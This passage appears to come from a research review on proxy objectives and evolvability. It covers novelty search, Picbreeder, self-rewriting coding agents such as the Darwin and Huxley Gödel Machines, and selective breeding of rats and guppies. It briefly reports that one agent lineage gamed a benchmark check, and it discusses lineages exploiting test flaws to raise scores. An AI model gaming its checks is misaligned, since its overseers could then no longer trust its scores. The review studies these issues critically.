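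Sinha and Chen's search took 0.35 GPU-days and found a network with 97.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that the novelty objective helps, because they don't report the same search without it. Weight sharing accounts for most of the reduction in compute. EvNAS, another evolutionary search with shared weights, reached between 96.93% and 97.39% in four trials, so the 0.07-point improvement over its best trial is much smaller than the spread between trials.

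The measure also compares designs rather than behaviour, so it can count two descriptions of the same network as different. NAS-Bench-201 contains many such duplicates. A behavioural measure could compare which validation images each network gets wrong. But Lehman and Stanley warn that classification has no equivalent of walls or physics to limit the possible behaviours, so novelty search may not suit it without some artificial restriction.

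Keeping a variety of designs did not improve results quickly in Auto-Research Arena either, where the diversity-preserving method had the lowest rating of the methods that use a language model.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where visitors evolved pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took the coordinates of a point and output its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked the ones they liked, and received mutated versions of them. Others could continue from any published picture, and nobody set an overall goal.

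Visitors to the Picbreeder website evolved a picture of a skull in 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley (2013) report in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* that 20 automated searches using the same algorithm, with the skull as their objective, all failed, although each ran for 30,000 generations. The picture's ancestors didn't look like skulls, so a search that selected for resemblance would have discarded them.

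Gradient training can reproduce the skull, but the trained network computes it differently. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers. They then gave a network of the same architecture new random weights and trained it to match the evolved network's colour at every point. The two pictures were effectively identical. Because the input is only a position, the team could draw the output of every internal neuron as a picture.

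In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the internal pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the final layer. When the team varied one weight at a time, single weights in the evolved network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, while every weight in the trained network distorted the picture meaninglessly. The team calls the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation, meaning that it stores one regularity in several separate pieces and mixes it with unrelated ones.

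The two networks give the same output for every input, so no fitness proxy based only on outputs can distinguish them. Yet one is a far better starting point for drawing a new face, a difference that shows only in their mutated copies or their internal structure.

It is much less clear that the absence of an objective caused the difference. Picbreeder's visitors tended to like symmetry, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before the skull did. NEAT also builds networks from simpler ones, which may favour tidy structure. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, evolved larger networks than the originals. This suggests that the algorithm doesn't fully explain the difference, though network size is only an indirect sign of disorder.

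It is unclear whether large models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it used separate methods. GPT-4 could do both. The researchers say that more training may have merged the methods or just covered more cases without merging them. The skull network was trained on only one picture, so its training did little to encourage it to learn what skulls have in common. Training one network on many skulls would be a fairer test, which the team suggests as future work.

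### Clune's argument for AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a co-inventor of MAP-Elites and POET, proposed using such methods to produce general intelligence. An AI-generating algorithm would search over architectures, learning algorithms, and agents' training environments, so researchers would not need to identify every component of intelligence and work out how to combine them. Clune argues that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones in machine learning once enough compute was available, and that the same should happen with these three. Natural evolution also shows that a simple process without a blueprint can produce general intelligence.

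Wang and colleagues argue for including environments in the search. Agents competing at one fixed task, such as Go, won't learn to write poetry or invent mathematics, however long they compete. The tasks have to change as well, and eventually the reward does too.

Evolutionary search has produced a competitive optimizer and record-setting image classifiers, but mostly by starting from human designs or using parts that people had chosen.

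There is little evidence that an artificial search can keep producing novelty. In Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that competed for computer time, parasites evolved, followed by programs that resisted them. But Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar worlds, including Avida, all eventually struggled to produce anything new. Natural evolution shows that continued novelty is possible, but not how much computation it takes.

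The weakest step in the argument is the one from variety to generality. POET produced many walkers, each trained for its own course. The team didn't select for a walker that could handle many courses, leaving that to future work. A growing collection of specialists is not a general agent. Language models also acquired in-context learning by predicting a fixed body of text, so some general abilities don't require open-ended search.

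### What counts as open-ended

Lehman and Stanley cite two earlier definitions of open-endedness from artificial life. One requires a system to keep creating individuals more complex and diverse than the first ones, and the other requires it to keep producing adaptive traits. Their own definition requires only that the system keep producing novelty. They admit that a maze robot could satisfy it forever by finishing at slightly different points, which no human observer would find interesting.

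Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from an observer's point of view. A system is open-ended if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The two conditions are

$$\text{novel: for every } T > t \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \ell(t, T') > \ell(t, T)$$

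$$\text{learnable: } \ell(t', T) < \ell(t, T) \text{ whenever } t < t' < T$$

A sequence is novel if its later items get harder and harder to predict for someone who stops watching, and learnable if someone who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. A machine that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on isn't novel, because the pattern is soon obvious. Random static isn't learnable once the observer knows how often each value occurs. A good mathematics journal could be both, since its new results would baffle a reader who stopped 50 years ago but make more sense to one who kept up.

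Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use the term more loosely in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, applying it to a system of coding agents that edits optimization programs for 100 rounds to raise a fixed score.

Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes trivial novelty, but it depends on the observer and how they measure error. An observer who cares only about a robot's exact final position could still find endless novelty in a maze. The definition also does not require the items to be useful or the system to become more capable in general.

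### Choosing which differences count

Novelty search works when there are few ways to be different without being useful. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze so that robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. Programs for training neural networks can differ in even more useless ways, since a search can always add another line that does nothing useful.

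A description of behaviour can be detailed as long as it separates the stepping stones from everything else. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route instead of one made no significant difference in the original hard maze. But when the team described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in quite different parts of the maze looked the same, and novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

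The choice of which differences count as novel is therefore a proxy too, standing in for how useful a candidate will be to later ones, which nobody can measure at the time. Final position was an unusually good choice for the maze because the whole task was to reach a particular position, but general capability has no obvious equivalent.

Sipper and colleagues evolved the scoring rule along with the robots. Each rule was a pair of weights, one for closeness to the goal and one for novelty. The method did as well as novelty search or slightly better, but the researchers still chose both terms and defined novelty themselves.

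Woolley and Stanley let a person choose promising robots from a screen and run short bursts of novelty search. This solved the mazes with a quarter to a third of the evaluations that novelty search alone needed. Architecture search is harder to guide this way because nobody can see which direction leads on, as a person looking at a maze can. People also get tired after 10 to 20 generations.

Language models can judge novelty without getting tired, and their training text contains a great deal about what people find interesting. In *OMNI* (Zhang et al., 2024), a language model judges which new tasks would be interestingly different from those an agent has already mastered, and the agent then trains on tasks that are both interesting and learnable. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, has language models write new environments as code. A language model's judgement can filter out trivial variations that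 a distance formula would count as new. ASI-Arch's fitness included a similar judgement.

A language model used to judge interestingness is another proxy that the search can exploit. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, say that language models' assessments of their own proposals are unreliable, especially for candidates unlike anything in the available data. A search most needs the judge for those candidates. They also cite evidence that research ideas from language models lack diversity. Using the same model to propose and judge candidates could therefore narrow the search that the judge was meant to widen.

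Their remedy is to fit a separate predictor to real test results and use it to guide the language model. In Karpathy's training setup, this lowered bits per byte 2.4 times as much as letting the model reflect on its own results. The approach works for quality because each test measures it. But the value of a stepping stone shows only in its descendants, perhaps many generations later, so a predictor of interestingness would have far less data to train on.

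## Agents that rewrite their own code: benchmark score and capacity to improve

A self-rewriting agent is a program that uses a language model to edit its own source code. Evolutionary searches over such agents change the program around the model, which researchers call a scaffold or harness, and leave the model's weights and architecture fixed. The scaffold includes the prompts, the tools the model can call, the memory it keeps between steps, and the rules for when to retry or stop.

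Researchers have used these searches to measure a gap between proxy and target that is normally hidden, which makes them useful for understanding architecture search. A finished search over agents leaves a complete family tree with a benchmark score for every agent, so researchers can check whether the agents that scored well also had good descendants. Evolvability, a candidate's capacity to produce better descendants, is especially important here because each agent writes the code for its own children.

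### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected long-term score. Nobody can prove this for a practical agent, since the effect of a new tool depends on how the language model uses it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark test and an archive.

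The search starts from one simple agent with a tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. Each round has three steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
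3. The program tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if the child can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, a child gets another 140 tasks if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two.

Every child agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are now dated because the agents used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later model GPT-5 mini solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell tool and without any evolution.

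Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. When the starting agent wrote every edit, so that improved agents never modified code, scores rose early and then levelled off. Without an archive, each new agent replaced the previous one, and the search made very little progress on SWE-bench because one bad edit handicapped every agent that followed.

Removing the archive in this way also removed selection by score, so the comparison doesn't show that an archive works better than keeping only the best agent so far. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always modifies its best agent. In a later comparison on about 60 Polyglot tasks, SICA reached 25.4% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1%, a difference of one task. The family tree of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent is better evidence for the archive. Two of that agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents,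 so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

Some of the gains transferred to other benchmarks and language models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. When the team replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the starting agent scored 19.0%.

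The method assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, because rewriting its own program is a coding task. The two skills overlap, but a benchmark task describes the problem, while an agent improving itself has to decide what to change and leave code that later agents can build on. The score can also be unreliable, and one lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a check.

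### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption and built a search that relies on it less. They call an agent's capacity for self-improvement its metaproductivity. In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

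$$\text{CMP}(a) = \text{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here *C*(*a*) is the final clade of agent *a*, and *U*(*a′*) is the share of benchmark tasks that agent *a′* solves. The average is over the ways the search could continue. CMP depends on the search method as well as the agent, since an agent that the search never modifies has no descendants.

The team proved that a search with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that finding proofs uses none of the budget. A real search can only estimate CMP, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine does so by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

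$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests passed in the clade} + \text{tests failed in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A has a child B, and B has a child C:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Own score | Tests passed in the clade | Lineage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 25 of 40 | 0.63 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 20 of 30 | 0.67 |
| C | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |

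B itself has the lowest score, but its lineage estimate is higher than A's because it led to C. The estimate is an average, whereas CMP depends on the best agent in the clade. The search brings the estimate closer to CMP by giving more tests to agents that do well, so their results count for more in the average. If C had passed 8 of 10 tests instead of 16 of 20, B's estimate would be only 0.60.

The search chooses which agent to modify by drawing a random number for each one from a distribution centred near its lineage estimate and taking the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for lineages with few tests, so their agents are sometimes chosen. The search also tests agents one task at a time and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A budget of 800 tests produces about 55 agents. The Darwin Gödel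 Machine, by contrast, has to finish a block of tests on each new agent, even if the agent fails the first nine.

A new agent has no descendants, so its lineage estimate is just its own benchmark score. The search still depends on that proxy until the agent has children.

### How well the lineage estimate predicts

After each search, Wang, Piękos and colleagues recorded the best success rate among each agent's descendants and calculated how well it correlated with the number each method uses to choose parents. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, that number is the agent's own benchmark score.

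The lineage estimate had an unfair advantage because it included the best descendant's results, which it was supposed to predict. The team therefore based the prediction only on the agent's other branches, leaving out the agent's own tests and the entire branch containing its best descendant. The main figures give more weight to agents whose predictions are based on more tests.

| Method and predictor | SWE-Verified-60, weighted | SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
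|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, lineage estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicts its descendants' performance. The lineage estimate's advantage on SWE-Verified-60, a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, depends heavily on the weighting. By the best-of-*n* formula, raising the correlation from 0.444 to 0.778 would increase the expected gain from selection by 75%, while raising it to 0.512 would add only 15%.

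The comparison has other weaknesses. Each method produced its own family tree, and the correlation for an agent's own score as a predictor ranged from 0.285 to 0.444 on SWE-Verified-60 depending on the tree. If an agent has only one child, removing the best branch leaves no data, so the test can't measure how well the estimate works for young lineages. An agent with 20 descendants also has more chances to produce a high maximum score than one with two, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more descendants to the lineages it rates highly. That could raise the correlation even if all the agents were equally capable of improving. A cleaner test would give every agent the same number of children.

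At first, the Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks on each of two benchmarks. With 800 tests per search, it raised the score on SWE-Verified-60 from 40.0% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA, which hit repeated errors partway through. On Polyglot, it raised the score from 20.3% to 30.5%, compared with 27.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 25.4% for SICA. The saving in computing time was clearer. On SWE-Verified-60 it used 517 CPU-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it creates and tests agents in parallel.

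A longer search used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the search had never used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. SWE-agent, a leading hand-designed agent, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same language model.

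Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, also compared lineage selection with selection on the parent's own score. They measured the final agents on held-out tasks, averaging 12 runs for each result:

| Language model and benchmark | Starting agent | Own-score selection | Lineage selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.3% | 86.5% |
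| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% |

Lineage selection did better than own-score selection in all four settings, but the comparison favours it. Both methods had the same number of tests, but own-score selection used most of its tests to fit a predictor that it barely needed. It created 24 agents during the search itself, whereas lineage selection created 144 or 176. Darzi and colleagues' method divided its tests in the same way as own-score selection, but also used features of the proposed code change to predict whether the edit was worth testing. It had the highest average in every setting, though in one it led lineage selection by only 0.1 points.

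Better edits may matter more than better parent selection. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the lineage estimate but changed the information an agent gets when it rewrites itself. Earlier systems give it one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also give it either attempts at two different tasks, which helps it find a common fault, or another lineage's attempt at the task it failed. With a frozen open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The evolved program scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though on the same benchmark.

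CMP is also based on benchmark scores, a limitation that a better estimator can't remove. It measures an agent's capacity to produce descendants that score well on particular coding tasks, which may differ from its capacity to produce generally capable ones. A lineage that kept finding and exploiting new flaws in the tests would have a high CMP. Selecting agents by their descendants' scores makes the search less short-sighted, but doesn't correct a mismatch between the benchmark and general capability.

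### Hyperagents and a direct test of the capacity to improve

Outside coding, there is little reason to expect an agent's task score to reflect its capacity to improve itself. An agent that writes better poems isn't necessarily better at editing its own Python code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore combine a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the code in one editable program. The meta agent can also rewrite its own code, so the method of improvement can evolve along with the task agent.

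The team ran each search five times, selecting agents on their performance in paper review and robot control together. The review task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, and the robot task was to write a reward function that trains a simulated robot. The best agents' median score on held-out papers rose from 0 to 0.71, above the 0.63 of an existing hand-designed reviewer. The score on the robot task rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

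The starting score of zero in paper review exaggerates the gain. The first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning to format them correctly. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at a median of zero on both tasks, but a version the researchers adapted by hand reached 0.59 and 0.35. The difference between that version and the hyperagents was not statistically significant.

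Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also directly measured the capacity to improve. To calculate their measure, improvement@*k*, they froze a meta agent, let it create up to *k* new task agents, and recorded how much better the best one did than the starting task agent on held-out tasks. They gave meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot control 50 attempts at a new task, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

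| What came from the earlier search | Median improvement after 50 attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The capacity to improve had therefore transferred to a new subject, and nearly all of it was in the meta agent. The evolved meta agents recorded how scores changed over generations and kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, a meta agent wrote that a recent edit had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers, and recommended clearer grounds for rejection.

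The output format inflates these results too, because it again caused the starting task agent to score zero. Some of the 0.63 may come from meta agents having learned to fix the format on an earlier task. The advantage also shrank with a longer search. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, searches that started from the evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and searches from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

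Another experiment avoided the format problem by starting from a working hand-designed grader. The search raised the grader's held-out score from 0.67 to 0.70. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, because the tasks, language models and evaluation all stayed fixed.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

A fixed evaluator can stop being useful as agents improve, because it gives all the good ones similar scores. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, may have no reliable automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves the evaluators along with the agents they score. The name comes from Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

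Selection needs a stable score to make progress, so the search changes evaluators only at checkpoints. It works as follows:

1. Between checkpoints, the evaluators stay frozen. The search creates and tests agents and chooses parents by the lineage estimate.
2. At a checkpoint, the program tests the current evaluator and its evolved challengers on a fixed ground-truth set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
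3. A challenger takes over only if it wins on a cautious estimate of its accuracy, so that one lucky result is unlikely to be enough.
4. If the evaluator changes, the program erases every score the old one gave, recalculates the lineage estimates and resumes the search.

In a blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues explain that erasing the old scores mattered most. When they kept those scores in a control experiment, the old scores still dominated the ranking of agents, and the new evaluator barely affected it. Each replacement of the evaluator requires retesting agents, so the gaps between checkpoints grow, for example by doubling. This keeps the total amount of retesting proportional to the length of the search.

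On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the system still ran the usual tests but added an evolving reviewer that judged each code change. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent produced by the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. This is the system's most convincing result, because the held-out tests don't depend on the reviewer.

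For paper writing, the comparison used four automated reviewers. On average, they accepted 21.8% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator search and 38.8% of those from the Red Queen writer at a similar search cost. A writer from a search that used five times as many tokens reached 40.5%. One reviewer came from the Red Queen search itself, but without it the rates are 25.7%, 42.0% and 43.7%, so the advantage doesn't depend on it. Whether the papers were any good is unknown, because individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the last writer's papers and no human reviewed them.

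Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias in the reviewers. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. At a checkpoint, the team collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and began rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted about 30% of both kinds while keeping 80% accuracy on the human-written papers. Equal acceptance rates are the right goal only if the two kinds of papers are equally good, which the experiment didn't establish.

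The results for mathematical proofs were mixed:

| Proof-writing agent | Mean grade (out of 7) | Proofs with at least 6 points | Proofs with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built agent | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, shorter search | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, longer search | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

The shorter Red Queen search did no better than the search with the fixed evaluator. The longer one produced the agent with the best mean grade, but the hand-built agent wrote a larger number of fully correct proofs. The Red Queen agent's lead in mean grade depended on including the system's own evolved grader in the panel. Without that grader, the Red Queen agent scored 4.03 and the hand-built agent 4.08. The standard error of each mean in the table is about 0.4 points, so even the larger differences could be due to chance.

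The ground-truth set stops the evaluators from drifting, but also limits what they can learn to measure. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding other objectives, as they did for AI-written papers. The evaluators could also overfit the ground-truth set, though the cautious estimate of accuracy reduces this risk.

### Evolved harnesses against repeated attempts

An evolved agent should beat what the same computation could achieve without evolution. One alternative is test-time scaling, which spends extra computation on each task, for example by making several attempts and keeping the best. Gains from evolution can be hard to separate from gains from test-time scaling. One improvement the Darwin Gödel Machine found was to try a task several times and have a language model choose the best solution, so part of its gain came from using more computation per task.

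*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches directly on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Each method could make five attempts per task. The table averages the results for three language models, with and without access to the tests that check the answers.

| Method | Tasks solved without the tests | Tasks solved with the tests |
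|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Adapting the harness to each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When the tests were available, a multi-attempt method was counted as solving a task if any of its five attempts passed. Evolving a shared harness did worse than both forms of test-time scaling in each setting. With one attempt, the final harness solved 69.7% of tasks, about two points more than the starting harness, so most of the improvement to 79.0% came from having five attempts.

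A shared harness could still be worth evolving if it helped with new tasks without repeated attempts at each one. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best using another 10, and tested them on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4.

With only 34 test tasks, the study could have missed a gain of a few points. The search was also short, with five rounds and one attempt per task in each round. The longer Huxley-Gödel search used 8,000 tests and did improve results on unseen tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that Terminal-Bench leaves little room to improve a harness. A shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the models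 themselves.

The gains were much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out. Scores depend on how far the agent gets and how few actions it needs compared with a person. Both methods had a budget of 2,000 actions and started from the same harness, but only one could add memory, skills and tools as it played. Over 25 games, this ability raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Memory alone accounted for less than half of each gain. The tools the agents wrote included one that compares successive images of the game.

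Those gains came from adapting the harness separately to each game. The experiment didn't test whether a harness evolved on some games would help with others, so it doesn't contradict the lack of transfer on Terminal-Bench.

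## Traits that changed in breeding and digital evolution without being selected

Animal breeders can select on one measurement for many generations and then test the descendants on anything else. These experiments show how far improving that measurement also improves abilities that breeders did not select for. Digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that mutate and compete, provide another kind of evidence because researchers can rerun their evolution with a different measure of fitness.

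### Tryon's rats

In 1927 the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats at the University of California based on how well they learned a maze with 17 blind alleys. Each rat ran the maze 19 times for food, and its score was the number of times it entered a blind alley. *The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951) recounts that Tryon started with 142 unselected rats. He mated the best learners from the best litters with one another, and did the same with the worst learners from the worst litters. The two lines hardly differed in the first generation, but by the seventh they barely overlapped. Further selection had a negligible effect.

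A machine put Tryon's rats into the maze and an electric recorder counted their errors. In a 1963 experiment, Rosenthal and Fode told students that ordinary rats were "maze-bright" or "maze-dull", and the supposedly bright ones scored slightly better. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an overview of Tryon's work, points out that expectations could hardly have had this effect on his scores, since nobody handled the rats during a test. The difference between his lines was also far larger than the one Rosenthal and Fode found.

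The score was also very reliable. Tryon's *Individual Differences* reports a reliability coefficient of 0.99, which means that a second, equivalent set of trials would have ranked the rats in almost the same order. This proxy therefore had little noise, but it was hard to say what it measured.

Tryon advised against calling such a score "maze ability", because the name implies a capacity to learn all kinds of mazes. He preferred a literal description, such as "total blind entrances in a given 10-unit T-maze during 30 trials". Results from unselected rats supported his caution. In 141 rats, errors in his maze correlated 0.79 with errors in a second maze of the same type, after correction for measurement error. But other laboratories found correlations of about zero between maze errors and learning to open a puzzle box or to choose between a lit alley and a dark one.

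If the genetic correlations were similar and all the traits were equally heritable, the formula for correlated response would predict a narrow change. Two lines that differed by 4 SD on the first maze would differ by about 3.2 SD on the second and not at all on the puzzle box or the alleys.

### What the maze had selected

In 1949 L. V. Searle gave Tryon's two lines a wide range of other tests and found no evidence that they differed in learning capacity as such. The dull rats matched or beat the bright ones on several tests. The clearest differences were in motivation and fear. Bright rats worked hard for food and were timid in open spaces. Dull rats cared less about food but tried at least as hard to escape from water, and they were afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Tryon had also noticed that the bright rats were more upset outside the maze and the dull rats were more upset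 inside it.

A hungry rat that isn't frightened of the equipment will make fewer errors than an equally capable rat that is. The equipment protected the scores from human bias, but it may therefore have favoured rats that tolerated it.

The lines also differed in the solutions they tried. Krechevsky put the rats in a box with a choice of lit and dark alleys, but varied the correct choice at random so that the problem had no solution. The bright rats mostly tried rules based on position, the dull rats mostly tried rules based on light, and unselected rats tried about as many of each. A preference for position helps in a maze but hinders in a task that depends on light. In *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, Markowitz and Becker (1969) tested 100 descendants of the two lines. They called the traditional labels "clearly faulty" because the "dull" rats consistently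 did better at telling visual signals apart and at relearning after the correct signal changed.

Tryon thought that bright rats were better at forming an abstract sense of direction and distance. He trained 76 rats, then turned off the lights, covered the maze, swapped its sections and removed part of the route. By the third trial under these conditions, the rats' errors still correlated 0.95 with their earlier errors, so the good learners were not just following smells or repeating a fixed chain of movements. This supports some kind of spatial learning but doesn't show that the ability extended beyond the maze. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a recent meta-analysis, notes that a rat could solve a maze like Tryon's by learning a series of left and right turns, without any mental map. When Tolman and colleagues offered both lines a shortcut that a mental map would reveal, about equal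 numbers of bright and dull rats took it.

Tryon's experiment had only one bright line and one dull line. In any small closed population, some gene variants become universal by chance, so the two lines would have come to differ in ways unrelated to the maze. Heron repeated the experiment with similar results. According to Tryon, Heron's lines also differed somewhat on a second maze, but not in activity, hunger drive, reflex time or brain weight. Some of the differences in fear and appetite between Tryon's rats may therefore have arisen by chance.

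Hall's own rats changed in more ways. He put each rat alone in a brightly lit enclosure for two minutes on 12 days and counted the days on which it urinated or defecated, a sign of fear. In the fearful line, which he bred for high scores, the average rose from 3.9 days to 10.4 in ten generations. He had not selected on fighting, but in later tests 15 rats from the fearless line began 326 attacks, compared with 68 by 15 rats from the fearful line. Fearful males also had heavier adrenal and thyroid glands. Hall suggested that hormones from such glands lower the threshold for fear. If the same hormones affect fighting, selecting on one behaviour would change the other. Hall again had only one pair of lines, so chance could have contributed to the differences.

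### Guppies bred for larger brains

Tryon selected on performance and let the brain change in whatever way helped. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues instead selected guppies on brain size and then tested what the fish could learn. This is the closest biological case to selecting neural networks on their architecture.

*A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers bred guppies for larger and smaller brains. They started with three populations of 75 breeding pairs. Because a living guppy's brain can't be weighed, they let each pair breed, then killed the parents, weighed their brains and compared each weight with the one expected for a fish of that length. In each population, offspring of the top 20% of pairs started a large-brained line and offspring of the bottom 20% started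 a small-brained line. This produced three independent pairs of lines, so a difference that appears in all three is unlikely to be due to chance.

Relative brain size differed by 9% after two generations. By the fifth generation it differed by 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons, as Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) report in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*.

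The learning tests used food or mates as rewards. In the number test, a card with two symbols and a card with four hung at opposite sides of the tank, and food was always near the same number. The researchers then removed the food and recorded which card each fish approached first. In the maze test, males had two weeks to learn the way to a female. In the colour test, females found food under a red or a yellow disc. The researchers swapped the rewarded colour after 30 trials, and repeated this for a total of ten swaps. An animal that learns the rule "if the usual colour fails, switch" adapts faster with each swap.

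In the table, *P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if brain size had no effect.

| Test | Fish | Result for large-brained fish |
|---|---|---|
| Number of symbols | Females | Better (*P* = 0.006) |
| Number of symbols | Males | No clear difference |
| Maze, last three days | 36 males | Average of 47 seconds against 86 (*P* = 0.003) |
| First colour task | 96 females | No clear difference (*P* = 0.65) |
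| Learning after each swap | The same 96 | Faster (*P* = 0.01) |
| Memory after a two-day break | The same 96 | Better (*P* < 0.001) |
| Improvement from one swap to the next | The same 96 | No difference (*P* = 0.68) |

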